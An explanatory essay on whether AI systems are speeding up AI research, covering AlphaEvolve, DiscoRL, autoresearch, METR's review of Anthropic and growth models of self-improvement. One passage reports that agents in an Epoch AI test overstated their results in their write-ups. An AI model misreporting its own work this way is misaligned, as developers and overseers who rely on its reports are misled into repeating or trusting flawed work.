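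Another discovery affects AI training directly. To multiply large matrices (tables of numbers), a chip splits them into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve wrote a rule for choosing the tiles. Google collected the shapes that its engineers use, gave AlphaEvolve half of them and checked the rule on the rest. The rule sped up the calculation by an average of 23% compared with the engineers' own rule, and reduced Gemini's training time by 1%.

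The 23% speedup removed about 19% of the time the calculation takes (1 − 1/1.23). If that saved 1% of training time, the calculation originally took up about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

Some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical results are more general. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of the 49 needed by the best general method since 1969. Google published the method, so anyone can use it. But it saves only about 2% of the multiplications, and Google's reported savings in Gemini training came from how the matrices were divided into tiles, which doesn't change the underlying arithmetic.

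A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for what to discard from a cache (a small, fast memory), work that had previously taken people months. Outside companies were also using it. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up models of the forces between atoms roughly fourfold. Google DeepMind selected these successes, so we can't infer from them how often the system fails.

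Klarna and Schrödinger reused AlphaEvolve itself, which people designed, rather than a component it had made for Google. They ran new searches on their own problems and got their own solutions. Other groups have built their own versions, including *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. So far, a general tool made by people has mostly produced specialised parts, which isn't quite what the premise describes.

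### A learning rule that works in unfamiliar games

Automated searches for parts of AI systems are older than language-model agents. In the late 2010s, researchers used programs to try out large numbers of network architectures. In 2017, a related search at Google picked out Swish, a formula that controls how strongly each artificial neuron responds to its input. People had also proposed the same formula independently. This small discovery became a building block, since most language models now use a variant of Swish called SwiGLU.

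*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) took up a more ambitious target, the update rule by which an agent learns. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and uses this rule to change its behaviour. People normally write the rule as equations, after a lot of trial and error.

In a later system called DiscoRL, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Nature*, 2025) replaced the equations with a neural network. The network serves as the learning rule, taking in an agent's predictions and rewards and determining how the agent should change. It starts out random and useless. Many agents then use the same rule to learn at the same time, each in its own environment. The program calculates how a small change to the rule would have affected the agents' performance, makes the change that helps, and repeats the process.

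The agents also make some predictions that have no assigned meaning, which lets the search find new concepts. By the end, some of these predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards, or about how random the agent's future choices would be.

Oh and colleagues first discovered a rule on 57 Atari games, then used it without changes on two other collections, one of games with randomly generated levels and one of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. Adding those collections to the search produced a second rule, Disco103. The team tested both rules on Crafter (survival), NetHack (dungeon exploration) and Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles), which neither search had included. They report that the rules beat or competed with the best existing methods on several challenging benchmarks. The rules also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those in the search.

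The team released Disco103 along with its code, and outside researchers have started using both. *GREMLIN* (2026) follows the same discovery procedure on a small budget, training its agents for about 225 million steps, compared with 34 billion for the Atari rule. Its agents probably needed less experience because they read short lists of numbers instead of images. According to *GREMLIN*, the search for Disco103 used 2,048 cores of Google's AI chips for 60 hours. Few groups could afford to run that search themselves, but they can download Disco103.

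The Disco103 rule has limits outside the setting it came from. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tested it with several agents learning together and found that its behaviour depended heavily on the situation. Tuning made little difference. In one task, where agents had to move as a flock, better settings raised Disco103's score by only 0.001, compared with 0.062 for MAPPO, a standard method designed by people. If the rule works badly for someone's problem, they may not be able to improve it much by tuning.

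DiscoRL is still the clearest case of a search producing a reusable method. It is weaker evidence that AI systems do research, because people designed the search and chose the games and the network's inputs. The tests also covered only agents in games and simulated worlds, so they don't show whether such a rule could improve language model training.

### Karpathy's autoresearch run

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had a language-model agent try to improve the training code of a small language model. His system, autoresearch, let the agent change that code in any way. Schmid describes the rules in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*. The agent could edit only the file containing the training code, not the data preparation or the evaluation. Each experiment trained the model for about five minutes. If the score improved, the agent kept the change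 and built on it. Otherwise it went back to the previous version.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, so about 3% of its attempts worked. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. The time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an average of about 0.6% per change.

The gains held up on the larger model, unlike many small-scale findings. But that model was still tiny by commercial standards, and Schmid warns that the run wasn't a controlled study. Some of the 20 changes may not help elsewhere. For example, the agent noticed that Karpathy's code left out a multiplier in the attention calculation. Finding this mistake was useful, but the fix can't help people whose code already includes the multiplier.

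In October 2024, a new human-designed optimizer called Muon cut training time by 21% in a contest on similar code. (An optimizer is the method that turns errors into parameter adjustments.) This one idea achieved nearly twice the reduction that autoresearch got from 20 changes, though the starting points differed. The Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. So small, cheap experiments can lead to a major building block, but this one was a new method rather than a better setting.

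### Data and judgements from AI models

Of these cases, training data most easily passes all three tests. Text written by models, such as the K2 team's synthetic tokens, can cover almost any subject, and developers can use it to train models of any size or design.

Training data produced with AI can improve other companies' models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) count dataset creation among the research tasks that AI can already do, citing the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. R1 helped produce about 800,000 worked examples, which DeepSeek used to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba and Meta, companies that had no part in R1. Those models became much better at maths and programming.

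AI feedback is a related building block, in which a model judges answers instead of writing them. In an influential version that Anthropic described in 2022, a model compared two answers against a list of written principles, and its choices were used to train another model. This means people don't have to make every comparison themselves. The same model can also judge answers on many subjects.

However, a model that writes a million examples is mostly supplying labour. People usually decide what kind of examples to ask for, how to filter them and how much to mix into the training data, and most of the invention lies in those decisions. Agents are starting to take on more of this work. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. That shows an agent can carry out post-training, but not that it found a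 method other developers would want.

### A test of inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could come up with new methods by asking them to match the performance of a training method that people had recently published. It made sure that the models hadn't seen this method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. The agents could invent any method, and they ran experiments costing thousands of dollars.

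As Owen and Bye report, the best attempt by recent frontier models achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because Epoch AI picked SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human projects don't produce anything as good either. SDPO is also a single method, and another might have given a different result. But these agents had a measurable objective, as Karpathy's did, and still made little progress, so the lack of a score can't explain the failure. A plausible explanation is that a method like SDPO has several parts that only help once they are all in place, and a search that keeps only changes that raise the score right away tends to miss such combinations.

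The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. Other developers rely on write-ups to decide whether a method is worth trying. If they can't trust the write-ups, they have to repeat the experiments themselves, which uses up some of the labour that automation was supposed to save.

The public record contains fewer AI discoveries of this kind than one might expect. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found no appreciable acceleration in published algorithmic optimisation as of August. METR considers this puzzling because in January a research team used a simple model and very little compute to set new records on five optimisation problems. Frontier developers have announced internal savings and may be keeping the details private, in which case the savings are real but others can't build on them.

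### Did past progress come from a few large inventions or many small ones?

If most past progress came from small improvements, a process that finds them with few resources could replace much of human research. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace that gain to particular inventions by replacing parts of a small Transformer with older versions and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same quality.

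Most of the individual improvements saved less than a factor of two. They also overlapped. Together, all the changes the team tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the type of network that language models used before the Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. (Autoresearch avoids this error, since it tests each change on top of the ones it has already kept.)

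Two changes account for most of the rest. One is the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The other is a correction from 2022, known as Chinchilla scaling, to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues could explain a 3,360-fold gain in total, with 352-fold from the Transformer and 3.7-fold from Chinchilla. Because gains multiply, we compare their logarithms:

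$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln(3360)} \approx 0.88$$

So the two changes make up 88% of the explained gain, and everything else multiplies to only about 2.6-fold.

The Transformer's advantage is so large because it grows with scale. Suppose the avoidable error falls with compute C as C⁻ᵃ for the old design and C⁻ᵇ for the new one, with b larger than a. The factor by which the new design saves compute is then

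$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

which keeps rising as C rises. In the team's own experiments, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of quality and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

These figures depend on a lot of extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, about 13,000 times fewer than K2-Horizon's flagship. The analysis also covers only pretraining up to 2023, so it leaves open whether small improvements matter more in post-training, where agents have been working lately.

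Still, it points to a specific weakness in searches that use small models. Chinchilla scaling and the rule it replaced give nearly the same results at small sizes, so a search built on five-minute training runs would have found almost no gain from Chinchilla scaling and discarded it. Human researchers made the same mistake with the older rule, which was wrong partly because their models were too small.

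*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the problem in an extreme form. Let C now stand for capability, A for the quality of the algorithms and T for training compute:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

If T is 10, raising A from 10 to 1,000 achieves nothing until more compute is available. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also offers a different reading of the history, in which researchers found methods that work well at scale because they were trying to scale up. With a fixed supply of compute, they might have looked for other methods and found them.

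The large gains also came from different kinds of work. The Transformer was a new design, but the Chinchilla correction came from training more than 400 models of different sizes and carefully measuring the results. Agents can already do much of this second kind of work if somebody pays for the training runs.

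## Has AI progress sped up because of it?

Anthropic's models have probably been improving faster since late 2025, and help from AI is probably a large part of the reason. The evidence for other developers is mixed. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. OpenAI's base models began improving much faster in early 2026, but the company may mostly have been catching up after two slow years. Nobody has yet shown that the gains compound.

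To show that AI help has sped up progress, we need to show that progress is faster than the earlier trend and that extra compute, staff and money can't fully explain the difference. These inputs were already growing before AI could help much, so the earlier trend includes the effect of their growth, and they can explain a speed-up only if they began to grow faster. Suppose a company doubled its compute every year while its models gained 10 points a year on some scale, and the models now gain 20 points a year. Compute could explain the whole speed-up if it now quadruples every year, but it doesn't explain the speed-up if it still only doubles.

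A cleaner test would be to take AI away from half of a company's research teams for a year and compare the two halves. That would be very expensive for the company, so the evidence comes from trends instead.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed training compute, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models. METR didn't try those models itself, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that it never asked to.

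METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks. A combined index can still measure progress after models reach the top of any single benchmark. METR dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic staff could use it, which puts internal and public models on one timeline.

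The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions, such as a different distribution of task difficulty, METR got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low on the index, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

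Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This judgement also drew on evidence that METR couldn't publish, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. The estimates would have been especially useful, because algorithmic progress is progress in the building blocks.

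Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. If the company had moved compute away from safety work, its models could have improved faster without any help from AI. Readers have to take much of METR's conclusion on trust, although METR took no payment from Anthropic and openly criticised the redactions at the risk of losing access to companies later.

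Anthropic's public estimate was lower at first. Its August risk report described AI's effect on its research as a significant speed-up, but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

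On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The policy counts expected speed-ups as well as observed ones. Anthropic based its statement on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. The statement is therefore mostly a forecast and adds little to METR's evidence about the past year.

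### How much of Anthropic's speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. If the pace of progress doubled, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old pace. If the speed-up was only 1.3 times, AI help alone would have raised it to about 1.24 times. METR was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, but it thought factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

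The timing makes it hard to tell whether AI systems doing AI research have sped up progress. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored well above the earlier trend, and Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible, because their scores kept rising quickly afterwards.

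But the data could also contain both a jump and a smaller change of pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched it quite well. If human research produced the jump, AI help can explain only the faster progress that followed.

Compute for experiments is another possible cause. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a developer also uses compute to test ideas on smaller models. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple equation for the pace of software progress:

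$$\text{pace} \propto L^{0.55} \times E^{0.45}$$

If research compute (E) doesn't change, research labour (L), whether human or AI, has to rise about 3.5-fold to double the pace. If both rise together, doubling each is enough, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain (measured in logarithms). Some of the extra labour may come from hiring, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and puts AI's share of the speed-up below half.

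The result depends on how much Anthropic increased its research compute beyond the earlier trend. It also depends on whether we count AI's indirect effects. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test, AI was indirectly responsible for that part of the gain. Separating gains due to extra compute from those due directly to AI still matters for forecasting, because a company can't keep raising its compute budget as easily as it can copy software.

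In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. By the same equation, a 12-fold rise in labour with no extra compute would make progress 3.9 times as fast, about double METR's estimate. So either people overestimate how much AI helps them, or much of the extra work isn't very valuable. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

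Anthropic may also have adopted an important training method later than OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that is still updated, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models are trained with reinforcement learning to get better at working through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up in 2024 but showed one of similar size in late 2025. The agents of 2024 weren't good enough to help much, so few people credited them with OpenAI's speed-up, and perhaps agents don't explain Anthropic's either.

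METR had more evidence than this, since it saw Anthropic's internal records on reinforcement learning and on the compute used for each part of training. Its judgement therefore deserves some weight, but METR can't show outsiders why it rejected explanations like this one. If reasoning training caused the speed-up, Anthropic's progress should settle at its new pace, whereas if AI help caused it, the pace should keep rising as AI does more of the research, unless something else limits it.

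### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) by the technology news outlet Decrypt. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

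In an interview that The News International published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

The two statements may be compatible. METR observes in an informal note that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better models to further improvements, while others reserve it for progress that AI makes entirely on its own or that keeps accelerating. A developer whose models write most of its code already meets the loosest definition.

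AI help can also be a major factor in progress without making it faster. Improvements often get harder to find, so a developer may need more research effort each year to keep its index rising at the same rate. Suppose it needs 50% more effort this year than last year, and AI supplies all of the increase. Progress stays on trend, but it would have slowed without AI. So a steady index doesn't rule out a contribution from AI, though it is evidence against the claim that AI help has already made progress faster everywhere.

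Some of the difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind may come from measurement. Each company measures progress on its own index and compares it with its own earlier trend, so a slow period before the comparison starts makes later progress look faster. METR mentions this possibility for Anthropic, whose progress was relatively slow before late 2025. The companies may also use AI differently. Anthropic estimated in August that Claude was leading about a quarter of its research work, but that estimate isn't comparable with Google DeepMind's figure, which counts only code changes. Both companies assess themselves, although METR's work gives Anthropic's claims some outside support.

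### What pretraining loss measures

Capability indexes score finished models, so their scores reflect both the base model's quality and what developers do to it afterwards. The base model is the most general building block, since a company builds nearly all its later products from it. Pretraining loss measures the base model's quality more directly.

When a model predicts the next token, it gives each possible token a probability. To calculate the loss, we take text that the model hasn't seen and look at the probability q that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens, the loss is

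$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln q_i$$

and the perplexity is e raised to the power ℓ, which is why another name for the loss is log-perplexity. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, the loss is about 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. The model is then as unsure as someone choosing evenly between 2.8 options. Lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that perplexity, a simple measure of how well a model predicts text, tracks the core of AI progress. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, sees most other AI techniques as ways to use what a model learns from predicting a huge amount of text.

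A lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers, though. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more accurate model can have a worse perplexity if it is too confident. For instance, a model that answers yes-or-no questions with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time has a loss of about 0.67. A model that is right 70% of the time, but always with 99% confidence, has a loss of about 1.39, because its confident mistakes add so much to the loss.

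### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the loss is per token and uses natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the model at 0.76.

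*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new rate. The change is more striking because standard scaling laws predict the reverse, with each further reduction in loss taking more compute than the last.

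But the old rate was low because OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved for years. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone lowered the loss by 0.08, more than the first fitted line falls in three years. So the factor of seven compares OpenAI's recent progress with a period when most of its gains came from post-training.

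gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, therefore suggests that OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company struggled for two years to scale up pretraining while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it fixed the problems in about March 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use compute that it had already built up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model from that period as two years of research coming to fruition together.

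This explanation does not depend on AI having helped, and it fits the shape of the data well, so it should probably be the default until somebody rules it out. If it is right, the loss should soon start falling more slowly as the backlog runs out. OpenAI expects the opposite. Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027.

There are also problems with the measurements. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If its figures don't correct for the change, they may understate earlier progress, because longer tokens are harder to predict. The test text is also all code, so a model trained on more code could do better on it without getting better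 at predicting other kinds of text.

### Kaplan's objections, and the missing half

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits for loss and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, and developers could use the wait at each limit to find better ways to train models.

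The last two objections are about what developers would do under a limit, so they matter less for a record of models that OpenAI had already trained. The first objection applies to any use of loss to judge the pace of AI progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure.

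Loss can also improve without a matching change in capability scores. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, covers a METR research note on why OpenAI's loss broke from its trend while two capability indexes, including Epoch AI's, did not. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. For example, a weaker base model might gain more from longer reasoning than a stronger one, and so make up some of the difference.

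This gap matters to anyone investing in building blocks. Users of base models, the most general block, pay for what the finished system can do. If capability gains haven't sped up to match the sevenfold change in how fast base models improve, those users have gained far less than the loss curve alone would suggest.

### Why a faster pace isn't yet a compounding loop

Suppose a developer used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. If AI help gave it a one-time boost, it will keep making two units a year. If the gains compound, it might make two units this year, three next year and four and a half the year after. The first year looks the same in both cases, and METR's data cover only about one year since the change.

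A one-time speed-up is quite plausible, because some of the savings from automation happen only once. When AI takes over most of the coding, researchers can test ideas sooner. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to write. But once AI does all the coding, further speed-ups have to come from other parts of the research or from better ideas.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps. More capable models supply more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort (which also includes compute for experiments), and the effort produces more capable models. Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, thinks METR's findings are good evidence that the first step is stronger than he had expected. The findings are less informative about the second step. Progress doubled without faster growth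 in training compute, so extra labour seems to help on its own, but compute could still limit a much larger speed-up later.

Some of the faster progress may have come from improvements becoming easier to find, rather than from more research effort. Davidson points out that this would strengthen the loop, since each unit of research would then produce a larger gain. For the third step, this means that people who doubt that AI caused the speed-up should be more inclined to believe that research pays off well, unless they think faster hiring or more compute for experiments explains it. Davidson still concludes that the evidence could go either way, and Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains so far are too small to set off sustained acceleration.

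## When would the loop accelerate, and when would it fade?

If AI systems do all the research and computing hardware stays fixed, each software improvement has two effects. It lets the same chips do more research, and it uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next improvement is harder to find. Progress accelerates if the first effect is stronger and fades if the second is. Economists have a standard model for comparing the two, but most estimates put them too close together to tell from the data which would be stronger.

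### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI software, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

A is the software level. When A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. The left side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. R is research effort, which we can think of as the number of human or AI researchers. δ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

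The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers try the same ideas.

The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its role is easier to see if we divide both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of software:

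$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\, R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

If β is 0, a research team of fixed size keeps doubling the software's efficiency at a steady pace forever. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time efficiency doubles, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. Progress can slow like this because easy gains run out. For example, researchers could remove duplicated text from training data only once.

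While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Once AI systems do all of it on fixed hardware, R depends on the software, because doubling A lets the same chips do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Replacing R with A gives

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

So the growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually report this comparison as a single number, the returns to research effort:

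$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

When software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The automated loop accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. In the invented example of a research agent finding 10% savings, r was 1 when each saving took 11% more experiments than the last.

### Two cases

Let λ be 1, so that no work is duplicated. If β is 0.8, then r is 1.25, and each doubling takes 2⁻⁰·², or about 0.87, of the time of the one before. If β is 1.25, then r is 0.8, and each doubling takes 2⁰·²⁵, or about 1.19, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months in both cases, total software progress looks like this:

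| Time since full automation | r = 1.25 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 2 years | 38-fold | 9.5-fold |
| 3 years | 1,800-fold | 21-fold |

The two cases would be hard to tell apart with real measurements after one year, but they differ widely after three. Small changes in the inputs can also change whether the loop accelerates or fades. For example, keeping β at 0.8 but lowering λ from 1 to 0.7 gives an r of about 0.88, so the loop fades.

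Software can still improve quickly for a while when the loop is fading. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, describes a case where software takes one month to double just after full automation and r is 0.7. Each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about 30-fold in a bit under a year. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down from its starting pace, but not how fast that pace is.

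The threshold of 1 also applies only when AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, doubling the software doesn't double the research effort. If it raised total effort by only 30%, r would have to exceed about 2.6 for the loop to accelerate. A company can therefore get a large speed-up from AI, as Anthropic probably has, well before the loop can sustain acceleration.

### Estimates of r

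We can estimate r from human research, even though nobody has observed a fully automated loop, because r describes how software responds to research effort, whoever supplies it. To do this, we divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In one rough estimate, Eth and Davidson use a set of algorithms from across computer science, whose efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year. Over a similar period, the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4, though they advise being especially cautious about this estimate.

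*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects estimates closer to AI. Two come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), and one comes from a 2024 study of computer chess by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho.

| Estimate | Data | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
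| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several fields, with adjustments | none given | 1 to 4 |

The language-model estimate, whose range is entirely above 1, is the most relevant because language models are the systems now doing AI research. Chess programs are a much more distant comparison.

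Eth and Davidson's range for r is partly a judgement. They start from measured gains in efficiency, mostly the fall in compute needed to train a system to a fixed standard. These measurements leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, which multiply with better training methods and might raise r by up to a factor of two. They also leave out new abilities, which might raise r by up to another factor of two. Eth and Davidson then lower their best guess to between 0.5 and 2 after considering what would happen if the supply of hardware stopped growing.

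### Why past data may mislead

Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and that experiments would be the best way to improve it. One weak point is the measure of research effort. Suppose software efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92 a year, Tadepalli's central figure. (This is a continuous rate, so efficiency rises about 2.5-fold in a year.) Tadepalli also reports several growth rates for research effort, and r depends heavily on which one we choose:

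| Measure of research effort | Growth rate per year | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| staff at leading AI companies | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| staff plus compute for experiments | 1.15 | 0.80 |
| research and engineering staff across the whole sector | 0.21 | 4.4 |

None of these is clearly the right choice. Counting only a company's staff leaves out the ideas it takes from universities and competitors. Counting everyone in the sector includes many people who aren't trying to improve the best models.

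The measure of software progress is just as uncertain. The estimates that Tadepalli uses range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. The lowest is based on the 2.6-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues found from sources other than the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling. Most of the other data also measure the computing power needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers that a fixed set of chips can support depends on the computing power needed to run one. The two may or may not improve at similar rates.

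Growing hardware may have made past research look more productive than it would be on fixed hardware. It allowed more experiments, and it also let researchers work at new scales where nobody had yet looked for good methods, so they could make the easy discoveries at each one. The Transformer fits this pattern, since its advantage over older designs grows with compute. On fixed hardware, researchers would run out of unexplored scales, and β might be much higher than it was in the past.

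Finally, r changes over time. It must fall to zero as software approaches the best possible on given hardware. Eth and Davidson see no reason why this limit should be only slightly above the first systems that can automate research. They point out that such systems will probably train on far more compute than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests a lot of room to improve efficiency.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses human population as an example of r above 1. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, then 660, 140, 60 and 40 years for the next four doublings, as more people produced more food and better ways to farm. Growth then slowed, largely because people chose to have fewer children, although extrapolating in 2000 would have predicted an even shorter doubling. An accelerating trend can therefore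 end for a reason the model doesn't include, even after lasting for centuries.

### Capability and efficiency

The standard model treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Likewise, a million copies of an AI model that can't choose a good research question may be no better at choosing one than a single copy.

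Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary, and separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much AI gets done per unit of compute on those tasks. Doing an already automated task better counts as efficiency, because Tadepalli assumes that higher quality and lower compute use are interchangeable within a task.

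Both kinds of progress are necessary because each sets its own limit on research output:

$$R \le L + X \qquad\text{and}\qquad R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

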